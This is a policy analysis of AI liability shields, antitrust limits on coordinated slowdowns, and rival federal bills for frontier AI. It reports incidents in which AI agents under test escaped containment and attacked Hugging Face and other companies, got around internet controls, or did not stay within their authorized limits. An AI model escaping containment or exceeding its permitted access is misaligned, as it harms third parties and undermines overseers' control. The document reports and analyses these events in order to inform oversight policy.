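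AB 1405, a companion law that Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only state-registered auditors may offer audits of whether a company's controls meet California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking one during the audit.

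Without legal protection in return, developers have less reason to pay for a voluntary audit in California. A few may want one to reassure customers or to show a jury. If hardly any get one, supporters of the original bill can argue that the idea needed the legal protection to work.

### How liability changes a safety decision

An example with invented numbers shows what a shield does to a company's incentives. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $5 billion of harm to other people. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve this chance. On average it would prevent

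0.5% × $5 billion = $25 million

of harm a year, so the public would be better off if the developer bought it.

A developer that has to pay for every disaster it causes saves the $25 million itself, so it buys the safeguard. If it is completely shielded from liability, the safeguard saves it nothing in damages, though a disaster would still lose it customers and perhaps its best staff. Those losses would have to exceed $4 billion before the safeguard was worth $20 million a year to the company.

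Even without a shield, a developer worth only $2 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it 0.5% × $2 billion = $10 million, half of what it costs. This company doesn't buy it either, even though the law makes it liable for the full $5 billion. The same thing can happen to a rich company if victims are unlikely to win. In general, a company that is liable for any harm it causes buys a safeguard only if

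C < q × r × min(H, W)

where C is the safeguard's cost, r is how much it reduces the chance of disaster, q is the chance that victims can trace the harm to the company and win, and min(H, W) is the smaller of the harm and the company's wealth. In the example, even a company that could pay the full $5 billion stops buying the safeguard if q falls below 80%.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, because it leaves them to choose the precautions. He thought regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and he concluded that society often needs both. All of these conditions apply to AI. Developers know their models better than any official does, but a disaster could cost more than any company is worth,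 and victims might never find out which model an attacker had used.

By this reasoning, a state could sensibly give up some liability in exchange for regulation that served the same purpose. SB 3444 would not have given Illinois such regulation, because a developer could have published a protocol without the $20 million safeguard, followed it exactly and still been protected from liability.

Most American lawsuits apply a negligence rule, and a court would probably consider it careless to leave out the safeguard because it costs less than the harm it prevents. A developer that buys the safeguard owes nothing even if a disaster happens, while one that doesn't faces the full 1% annual risk of paying $5 billion, an average of $50 million a year.

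| Average saving in damages from the safeguard, which costs $20 million | Pays for every disaster | Pays only if negligent | Complete shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer worth over $5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Developer worth $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million | $0 |

Liability for negligence gives both companies a stronger incentive here, if courts can work out which safeguards were reasonable. SB 3444 would have removed this incentive for the most harmful disasters. Its exception for recklessness would have preserved some of it, since a developer that had calculated these figures and still refused to spend the money might well have been reckless. But a developer that had never made the calculation would have been less likely to be found reckless, so the exception would also have discouraged companies from studying their own risks.

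### Arguments for a shield

Some arguments for limiting liability are better than the ones OpenAI gave in Illinois. One is that companies may not be able to insure against the worst harms. In 2025, several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If no insurer will cover a risk and one verdict could bankrupt a company, investors might abandon a technology that would do far more good than harm.

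The exclusions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they mostly concern general policies for ordinary businesses, and an insurer may exclude a new risk from those policies in order to sell separate cover for it, as insurers did with cyberattacks. The usual precedent for a liability cap is the nuclear industry's, but SB 3444 did not require the insurance or the shared fund that accompany the nuclear cap. Weil told Politico that the comparison also fails because scientists understand fairly well how to prevent a nuclear accident, and regulators can make operators take those precautions. There is no agreement yet on equivalent rules for AI.

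Bullock suggested compulsory insurance as a better first step, because it would push insurers to work out how large the risks are. It could also solve the problem of the $2 billion company. An insurer that covered the full $5 billion would need about $50 million a year to break even without the safeguard and $25 million with it. If the insurer lowered the premium by the difference, the company would save $25 million by spending $20 million on the safeguard. This works only if insurers can judge which safeguards reduce the risk, and with no past disasters to learn from, their first estimates could be badly wrong.

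A second argument is that developers should not have to pay for other people's crimes. A company can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it can't watch everyone who uses the model, and a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. This is a fair reason not to make developers pay for every misuse, but a weaker reason for a shield, because a developer that took reasonable care already has a good defense against a negligence claim. The argument doesn't apply to the second kind of harm in SB 3444, in which a model acts without meaningful human intervention. There may then be no criminal to blame, and the developer may be the only company the victims could sue.

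Developers also want to know in advance what the law expects of them. Under negligence law, a jury decides after a disaster what would have been reasonable, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before, and juries in different states may disagree. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favored certification partly because it would make the rules more predictable and reward companies for reducing risks early. Predictability is the most convincing argument for a safe harbor, but the argument depends on the quality of the standard. A developer that had passed a hard test could reasonably expect some protection. The reports in SB 3444 would not have tested anything, and liability protection in one state would not have given developers a uniform rule in the other forty-nine.

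### What victims and the public would lose

Like the nuclear cap, a shield moves the cost of a disaster from the company to victims and taxpayers. In the example, victims who could have claimed $5 billion from a careless developer would recover nothing from it unless they could prove recklessness. Without a shield, they could recover up to $2 billion from a developer worth that much. They would still be at least $3 billion short, so liability alone doesn't guarantee full compensation.

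Lawsuits also produce information. During discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses under oath. In the 1990s, American tobacco companies had to release millions of internal documents this way, which showed that they had known much more about the dangers of smoking than they had admitted. Discovery can be slow and expensive, and courts often keep trade secrets confidential, but it can reach documents that a developer would leave out of a safety report it wrote and redacted itself.

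SB 3444 would have made discovery harder for victims to get, because a judge can dismiss a weak claim before discovery starts. To avoid dismissal, victims would have needed enough facts to make an accusation of recklessness plausible, but the best evidence of what a developer knew is usually in its own files.

SB 3444 would have protected developers from a kind of lawsuit that nobody has yet had reason to bring. Most of the well-known lawsuits over harm to people so far concern one victim each. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In an earlier case in Florida, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. A federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025, and the company later agreed to settle. The bill would not have affected either suit,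 because neither involved 100 victims. It probably would not have affected the suits over OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face either, unless the damage reached $1 billion.

Other legislators want to make it easier to sue AI developers. The day after Cunningham filed SB 3444, another Illinois senator, Rachel Ventura, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). The bill sets out when people can sue an AI developer over a defective design or inadequate warnings, as they might sue the maker of a dangerous machine. A company that substantially changed an AI product would be liable as if it were the developer, which partly answers the complaint that developers are held liable for what others do with their models.

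Congress has not settled who should pay for a large AI disaster. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A developer that endorsed the bill would accept more liability, as Anthropic did for harm to children when it supported SB 3261.

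## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development together

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on cyberattack tasks when they escaped from their closed environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its own models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Both developers then paused some training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. According to the Press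 Trust of India, OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September after another agent got around its internet controls. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses. He gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. And although the attack on Hugging Face did little damage, he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

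He did not ask for a halt. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so an extra year or two of research could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take in strict order:

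1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organization, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as its own employees. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as finished models.
2. Coordination among democracies. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast their models improve.
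3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were legally difficult. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested in a footnote that governments could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. Developers might then agree to limit, for example, the computing power they use for training or how much they rely on AI systems to improve other AI systems.

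WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax." The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI industry, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

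### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without looking at the effects. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement the same way, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal.

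The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition was itself harmful. Amodei's warning about a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" is close to the society's argument.

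A hypothetical example shows why such agreements raise legal suspicion. Suppose two developers share a market equally, and each spends $10 billion a year on training to keep up with the other. If only one halves its spending, it falls behind and loses customers. If both agree to halve it, each keeps its market share and saves $5 billion a year, while customers wait longer for better models. A cartel would make the same agreement, so outsiders can't tell from the agreement alone whether the companies want time for safety research or just to save money. Amodei described giving developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" as a benefit of coordinated pacing.

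Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said companies could normally exchange technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several current and former officials who doubt that AI developers need an exemption to work together on safety. One of them, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concern. Companies can also ask the department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

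Supporters of an exemption reply that company lawyers are more cautious than former officials. Just Security published an argument that the law is too unclear for those lawyers to let researchers simply contact their counterparts at another developer, and that startups are least able to afford the legal review. This is a good case for clearer guidance on sharing information, but it doesn't justify letting companies agree on how fast to develop models.

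On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together. Both reports may be accurate, since a joint slowdown probably needs an exemption even if safety talks probably don't.

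### The Senate's antitrust bill

On July 23, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill with a narrower exemption, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Much of the bill's purpose was to help American developers resist distillation attacks, in which a foreign company copies a model by training its own on that model's answers, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office. The bill would also let companies share information about cyber and biological threats and about losing control of AI systems. Banks's office (2026) said it would keep the existing rules against price-fixing and monopolization.

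PRIA's summary suggests that the bill would let companies not only share information but also agree "to delay or limit AI". Two developers that found the same dangerous ability in their models could perhaps agree to hold both models back. It is less likely that they could agree to train more slowly in general, because the sponsors wanted to protect only responses to defined national security risks. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or made AI less secure. But the bill would protect their submissions from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn what the companies had agreed.

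*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier that year. Congressional leaders had still not released the final bill in early December, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland), so the exemption could still change or disappear.

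### The charge that the leaders want protection

Many critics on the right applied Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the familiar argument that heavy rules would crush new companies. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, published before the September essay, compares such rules to a drug approval process that brand-name manufacturers designed to keep out generics. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the exemption as well as the developers, and said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

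Trump also opposed the companies' proposals, but his view of who would profit contradicted that of the capture critics. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Whether the leading developers would profit depends on the kind of limit they agree to. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a smaller competitor. If every developer has to improve its models at the same reduced rate, Anthropic keeps its lead. Holland & Knight describes another possible design, in which a developer whose model reaches a certain dangerous ability must pass safety checks before going further. Anthropic would reach that checkpoint first and have to wait, so the competitor could catch up. Stigler's theory predicts that the leaders would prefer the same rate for everyone. Amodei called for limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress,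 which could mean either design.

The second part of the charge is that regulation would help developers avoid blame. Townhall argues that if Washington writes detailed rules, a large developer can say after a disaster that it followed them, and leave taxpayers to bear the cost. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further in RedState. He suspects that developers want the government to limit their liability, as it has for vaccine makers, although he admits there is "scant evidence" of such a plan. OpenAI's initial support for the liability shield in Illinois is better evidence than any he offers. But OpenAI later disavowed that shield and Anthropic opposed it, so the episode can't support the same accusation against both companies.

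### The charge that developers want to escape existing law

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that developers have asked for immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator just for AI, and a federal law that displaces state laws. She thinks each request would free them from a law that already restrains them. To explain the requests, she says that technology investors got used to special treatment under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. She adds that people who work on AI know a lot about forecasting but little about law, and that immunity could be worth trillions of dollars.

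Teachout argues that liability can stop a dangerous product before anyone builds it. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks. If it admits that its product might cause a catastrophe, investors will expect ruinous lawsuits and refuse to fund the product. She thinks collusion would weaken this pressure, and that companies can share safety information without colluding. She doesn't spell out every step, but victims would find it harder to prove carelessness if all the leading developers had agreed on the same standard, because they couldn't point to a more careful competitor.

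Teachout's account of investors is too optimistic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive publicly warned of catastrophe. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Investors may not believe the warnings, or they may reason that a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes.

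Khan, the former Federal Trade Commission chair, points to product liability and negligence law, states' power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, and existing criminal laws that prosecutors can use against the worst conduct. Meta also began a self-governance program in 2018, and jury trials later revealed that it had concealed evidence of harm to children. Teachout told the Los Angeles Times that people were giving too much weight to OpenAI's claims that it never intended any harm. Her view has support in negligence law, which doesn't require victims to prove intent.

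California sued over the Hugging Face attack under older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, which suggests that Khan is right that a state can act without a new AI statute. But the state sued four months after the attack. Courts can order a company to change what it does, but they can't inspect every model before release, and a lawsuit over a true catastrophe would come too late.

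Khan accepts this. She wants Congress to consider compulsory testing of advanced AI, independent supervision, and breaking up the largest companies. Townhall also says that existing negligence and fraud laws could address many of the problems, but uses this as a reason to avoid new laws. Khan is less fair to Amodei when she writes that he proposed letting AI companies police themselves. He also wanted regulation that would bind developers unwilling to cooperate. Her criticism applies much better to the voluntary White House accord.

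### Warnings before a share offering

Another explanation is that the warnings are advertising. Warning that a product might take over the internet implies that it is very powerful, and Anthropic was about to ask investors for money. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a post on a personal blog, says the company's marketing department "is called 'existential risk.'" Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, grants that Amodei's concern was genuine, but points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share offering.

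The essay would be a strange advertisement, because it told customers that the next models should arrive later and reminded them that Anthropic's own models had caused incidents. AI-related stocks fell around the world on the first trading day after it appeared, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report. The fall is only weak evidence, because it doesn't show what investors would pay for Anthropic, whose shares were not yet on sale. An NDTV Profit headline also said that OpenAI had put the brakes on its own 2026 share offering, which doesn't suggest that the company was hurrying to profit from public fear.

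Amodei gave the Senate similar warnings in 2023, long before the offering, so the offering can't explain why he holds these views, though it might help explain when he chose to repeat them. A company also has a commercial reason to warn people before it sells shares. Investors can sue if it hides a serious risk, and a public warning makes it harder for them to claim that they didn't know.

### The pauses as evidence of motive

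The pauses are better evidence of real concern than anything Amodei or Altman wrote. A company that cared only about its reputation would look for visible safety measures that did little harm to its business. Pausing training is visible, but it delays new products while competitors keep working. Shelving a model weeks from release hurts the company more, because it has already paid for most of the work.

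OpenAI announced its wider pause ten days after Ferguson had made clear his view of an antitrust exemption, without waiting for anyone else to agree. This also counts against the idea that developers wanted a slowdown only as a cartel, because in the example with two developers, the one that slows down alone loses customers.

Other motives could have led to the same decisions, though. The pauses followed incidents that the public already knew about or soon would. A developer that continued the same training after its agents had broken into another company would have risked looking reckless in court, so a company worried only about lawsuits might have paused too. A model that ignores the limits its users set is also a bad product, so even a developer that doesn't fear AI will end the world could have had a commercial reason to pause.

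The pauses were also partial. OpenAI's first one covered a single kind of training, and Anthropic's covered only some of its training environments. No one outside the companies could extend them. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Stronger evidence would be a pause that no incident had prompted, or a contract that let an outside party decide when a pause could end.

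### The employees' letter

By July 30, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says the signatories included chief scientists, company co-founders and Amodei. Amodei borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" in his essay six weeks later.

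An engineer who signs such a letter has different interests from the company. A lobbyist may want a rule because it burdens a competitor or displaces a state law, but an ordinary employee gains little from either and may annoy the boss by signing. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon went further and resigned in September, warning that AI developers' own staff sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Trent.

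The letter is only partial evidence that its signers acted from conscience. Many employees own shares, which could gain value if a slowdown protected their company's lead, and the founders' signatures make it hard to treat the letter as a revolt against management. But the letter does make it less plausible that a whole company has a single motive. A developer can employ frightened researchers, lawyers who want protection from lawsuits and executives who want a successful share offering, all of whom can support the same proposal.

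Critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop its work when companies could stop on their own. The usual answer is that other people would carry on. That is convincing when one engineer resigns, but less so for 1,100 people, including several chief scientists, because a developer could not easily replace them all.

### Evaluators and public oversight

Embedded evaluators were the part of Amodei's plan that needed no change in the law. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a strong reason not to lose the company it evaluates as a client. The magazine also questions the independence of METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. Part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the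 company's president. This is a weaker conflict than a direct payment, but Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, reasonably asks how anyone would choose the evaluators.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Without such penalties, an evaluator with full access could still discover a great deal, but could only report it and hope that the company or the public acted.

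A more favorable comparison is with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a member of INPO's advisory board argues that embedded evaluators could likewise find new risks and teach companies to avoid them. He expects AI developers to be less willing than power companies to lend their best staff, for fear of losing employees or company secrets, but thinks enough worried engineers would take the work if it paid well. He admits that industries usually police themselves because they fear that the government will do it instead, and that the American government seems no longer able to make a believable threat.

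Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants the government to take that role back. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, and he wants democratic institutions to write the rules. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Wheeler and Levin, 2024) had already proposed a way for developers to cooperate without forming an alliance against competitors. Companies would help develop safety standards under public supervision, the market would reward companies that exceeded them, and officials would keep checking compliance.

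This would solve much of the antitrust problem, because developers could contribute their expertise without privately agreeing on how fast to work. It would not remove the risk of capture, since the companies would still know more than the officials supervising them. Lau and colleagues say the Trump administration considered something similar in July. They cite a Bloomberg report that it might create a watchdog for AI models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The agency can overrule that body, a power nobody yet has over an AI developer's evaluators.

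## Anthropic's draft federal bill and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal AI law in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. By October, Anthropic had turned its plan into a draft bill, and two House members had already put forward a competing text. Comparing the two texts clause by clause shows what a company asks for when it writes the bill itself.

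### The June proposals

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on June 2, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. It recommends what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt what similar laws already written by several states have in common, then preempt state rules on the same risks. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

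OpenAI also wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff. Under this proposal, the center could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wrote that the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors" from lawsuits, a few weeks after it disavowed the liability shield in Illinois. OpenAI's incident-reporting plan covered only "deployed models", so it might not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

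Anthropic (2026) went further on enforcement in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published on June 10. It wanted developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Every six months, developers would publish a report on these risks, and an outside evaluator would publish a review of each report.

The framework gives legislators a choice of enforcement powers. In one version, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, hired an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To guard against abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court first, or they could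 let it restrict a model immediately in an emergency but require it to lift the restriction if a court did not approve.

In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected people to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules that would lock in its dominance. Four months later, the main complaint about Anthropic's draft bill was that its rules were too weak.

### The two texts side by side

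Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Anthropic had been showing it to members of Congress, and a spokesperson told Reuters that it represented the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

The competing bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June and introduced the resulting bill in July. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, another sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil-society advocates with improving the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

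| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | June framework's test: models over 10²⁵ calculations, plus over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Models over 10²⁶ calculations, plus over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Public documents | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same |
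| Incident reports | To the Commerce Department | To the Commerce Department, within 72 hours |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Yearly compliance auditor; the largest developers also need an evaluator with a Commerce license |
| Who hires and pays them | The developer, whatever the result | Same |
| Commerce's power to set standards | Almost none | Broad |
| Harm that justifies stopping a model | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Same |
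| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later |
| Other federal agencies | May not suspend a model | May not restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Preempts rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; also stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Preempts rules on the same three subjects |

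### Coverage, tests and reports

The FRONTIER Act has three levels of duty. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents. A large developer, as defined in the table, must also write and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and regularly send Commerce a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The heaviest duties apply to developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which must keep a licensed evaluator that reports at least every six months.

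Anthropic's June framework is stricter than the FRONTIER Act about companies that spend a lot but sell little. It would cover a developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI research and earns almost nothing, since either high revenue or high spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act would give that developer only the lightest duties, because its heavier duties require both. Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law if dangerous models became cheaper to train. Legislators trying to lock out startups would be unlikely to set the thresholds this way.

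The proposals also differ on which incidents developers must report and how quickly. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours. Anthropic's framework gave developers 15 days and counted a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. The October draft may have narrowed this gap. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits the draft with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research, and with good security provisions.

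Unlike Illinois' auditors, the licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. But the bill's definition of adequate is surprisingly permissive: a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. Suppose a model should bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The average loss is

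1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so the model passes. The more useful a model is, the more danger the test allows, and developers would supply much of the evidence about usefulness. Commerce could tighten the test somewhat through the minimum requirements it sets for assessments.

The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as in California, but it counts each day as a separate violation, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million. Anthropic's June framework proposed penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, which a rich developer would find harder to ignore.

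### Stopping a dangerous model

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that no publicly known AI incident has caused harm on the scale the draft requires. The threshold still has a use, because it concerns what a model might do in the future.

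The word "imminent" could be a bigger obstacle than the figures. In his September essay, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a disaster that was then at least six months away. A judge could easily decide that such a disaster was not imminent and refuse to act on it.

The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "imminent" but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the disaster itself does not have to be close. A model that could help someone build a weapon today might meet this definition even if nobody was known to be planning an attack.

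The procedures differ even more. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce must take a detailed case to the federal district court in Washington to block a model. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, without warning the developer if the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. The developer can demand a hearing at Commerce, but until there is a final order, courts can review the suspension only on constitutional grounds. A judge can overturn a final order only if it is unlawful or unreasonable. Anyone who breaks an order can be fined up to $10 million a day, and a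 deliberate violation can carry up to ten years in prison.

If competent experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous and the evidence is evenly balanced, the model stays available under Anthropic's draft because Commerce has not persuaded the judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, it probably stays suspended because the Secretary's decision was reasonable. Evidence about new models will often be uncertain, so which side prevails when the evidence is balanced may matter more than the bills' shared threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

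### The argument about political abuse

On June 12, two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Trump administration used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from all public use. CNA reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks and that the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

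Charlie Bullock, who works at the same institute, thinks this history could justify some of the draft's weaker clauses. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, Bullock says that broad rulemaking and emergency shutdowns are the powers most easily abused by a president who disliked a particular AI company. Someone who takes safety seriously but distrusts the executive branch might therefore want to limit them.

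This is a good argument, and it applies to the FRONTIER Act. A hostile Secretary could suspend a competitor's model for 45 days, more than twice as long as the June suspension, before any court could review the evidence. The bill's protections require the Secretary to give Congress a copy of every order within three days and bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still restrict a model for a different stated reason, such as ordinary export control.

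Congress could guard against abuse with a less restrictive rule than Anthropic's, though. It could let Commerce suspend a model at once and have a judge review the evidence within a few days, which is close to an option in Anthropic's own framework. Fear of abuse also does not explain why Anthropic wanted to limit state courts, which the president does not control.

### Preemption and Anthropic's June promise

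Mollenkamp reported in June that the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill would preempt state laws on narrower subjects, but with no end date. States could not enforce their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, though a state attorney general could sue under the federal law instead. States could still enforce general laws, consumer protection laws and rules to protect children. California's suit against OpenAI could therefore probably continue under the state's nuisance and unfair-competition laws, but the state might no longer be able to rely on breaches of SB 53.

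Anthropic's draft would displace laws on the same three subjects. It would also bar states from suspending models, which could matter in a case like California's, where the Attorney General wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI. Under that clause, a judge might still be able to impose a fine but not take a model out of use to prevent a catastrophe.

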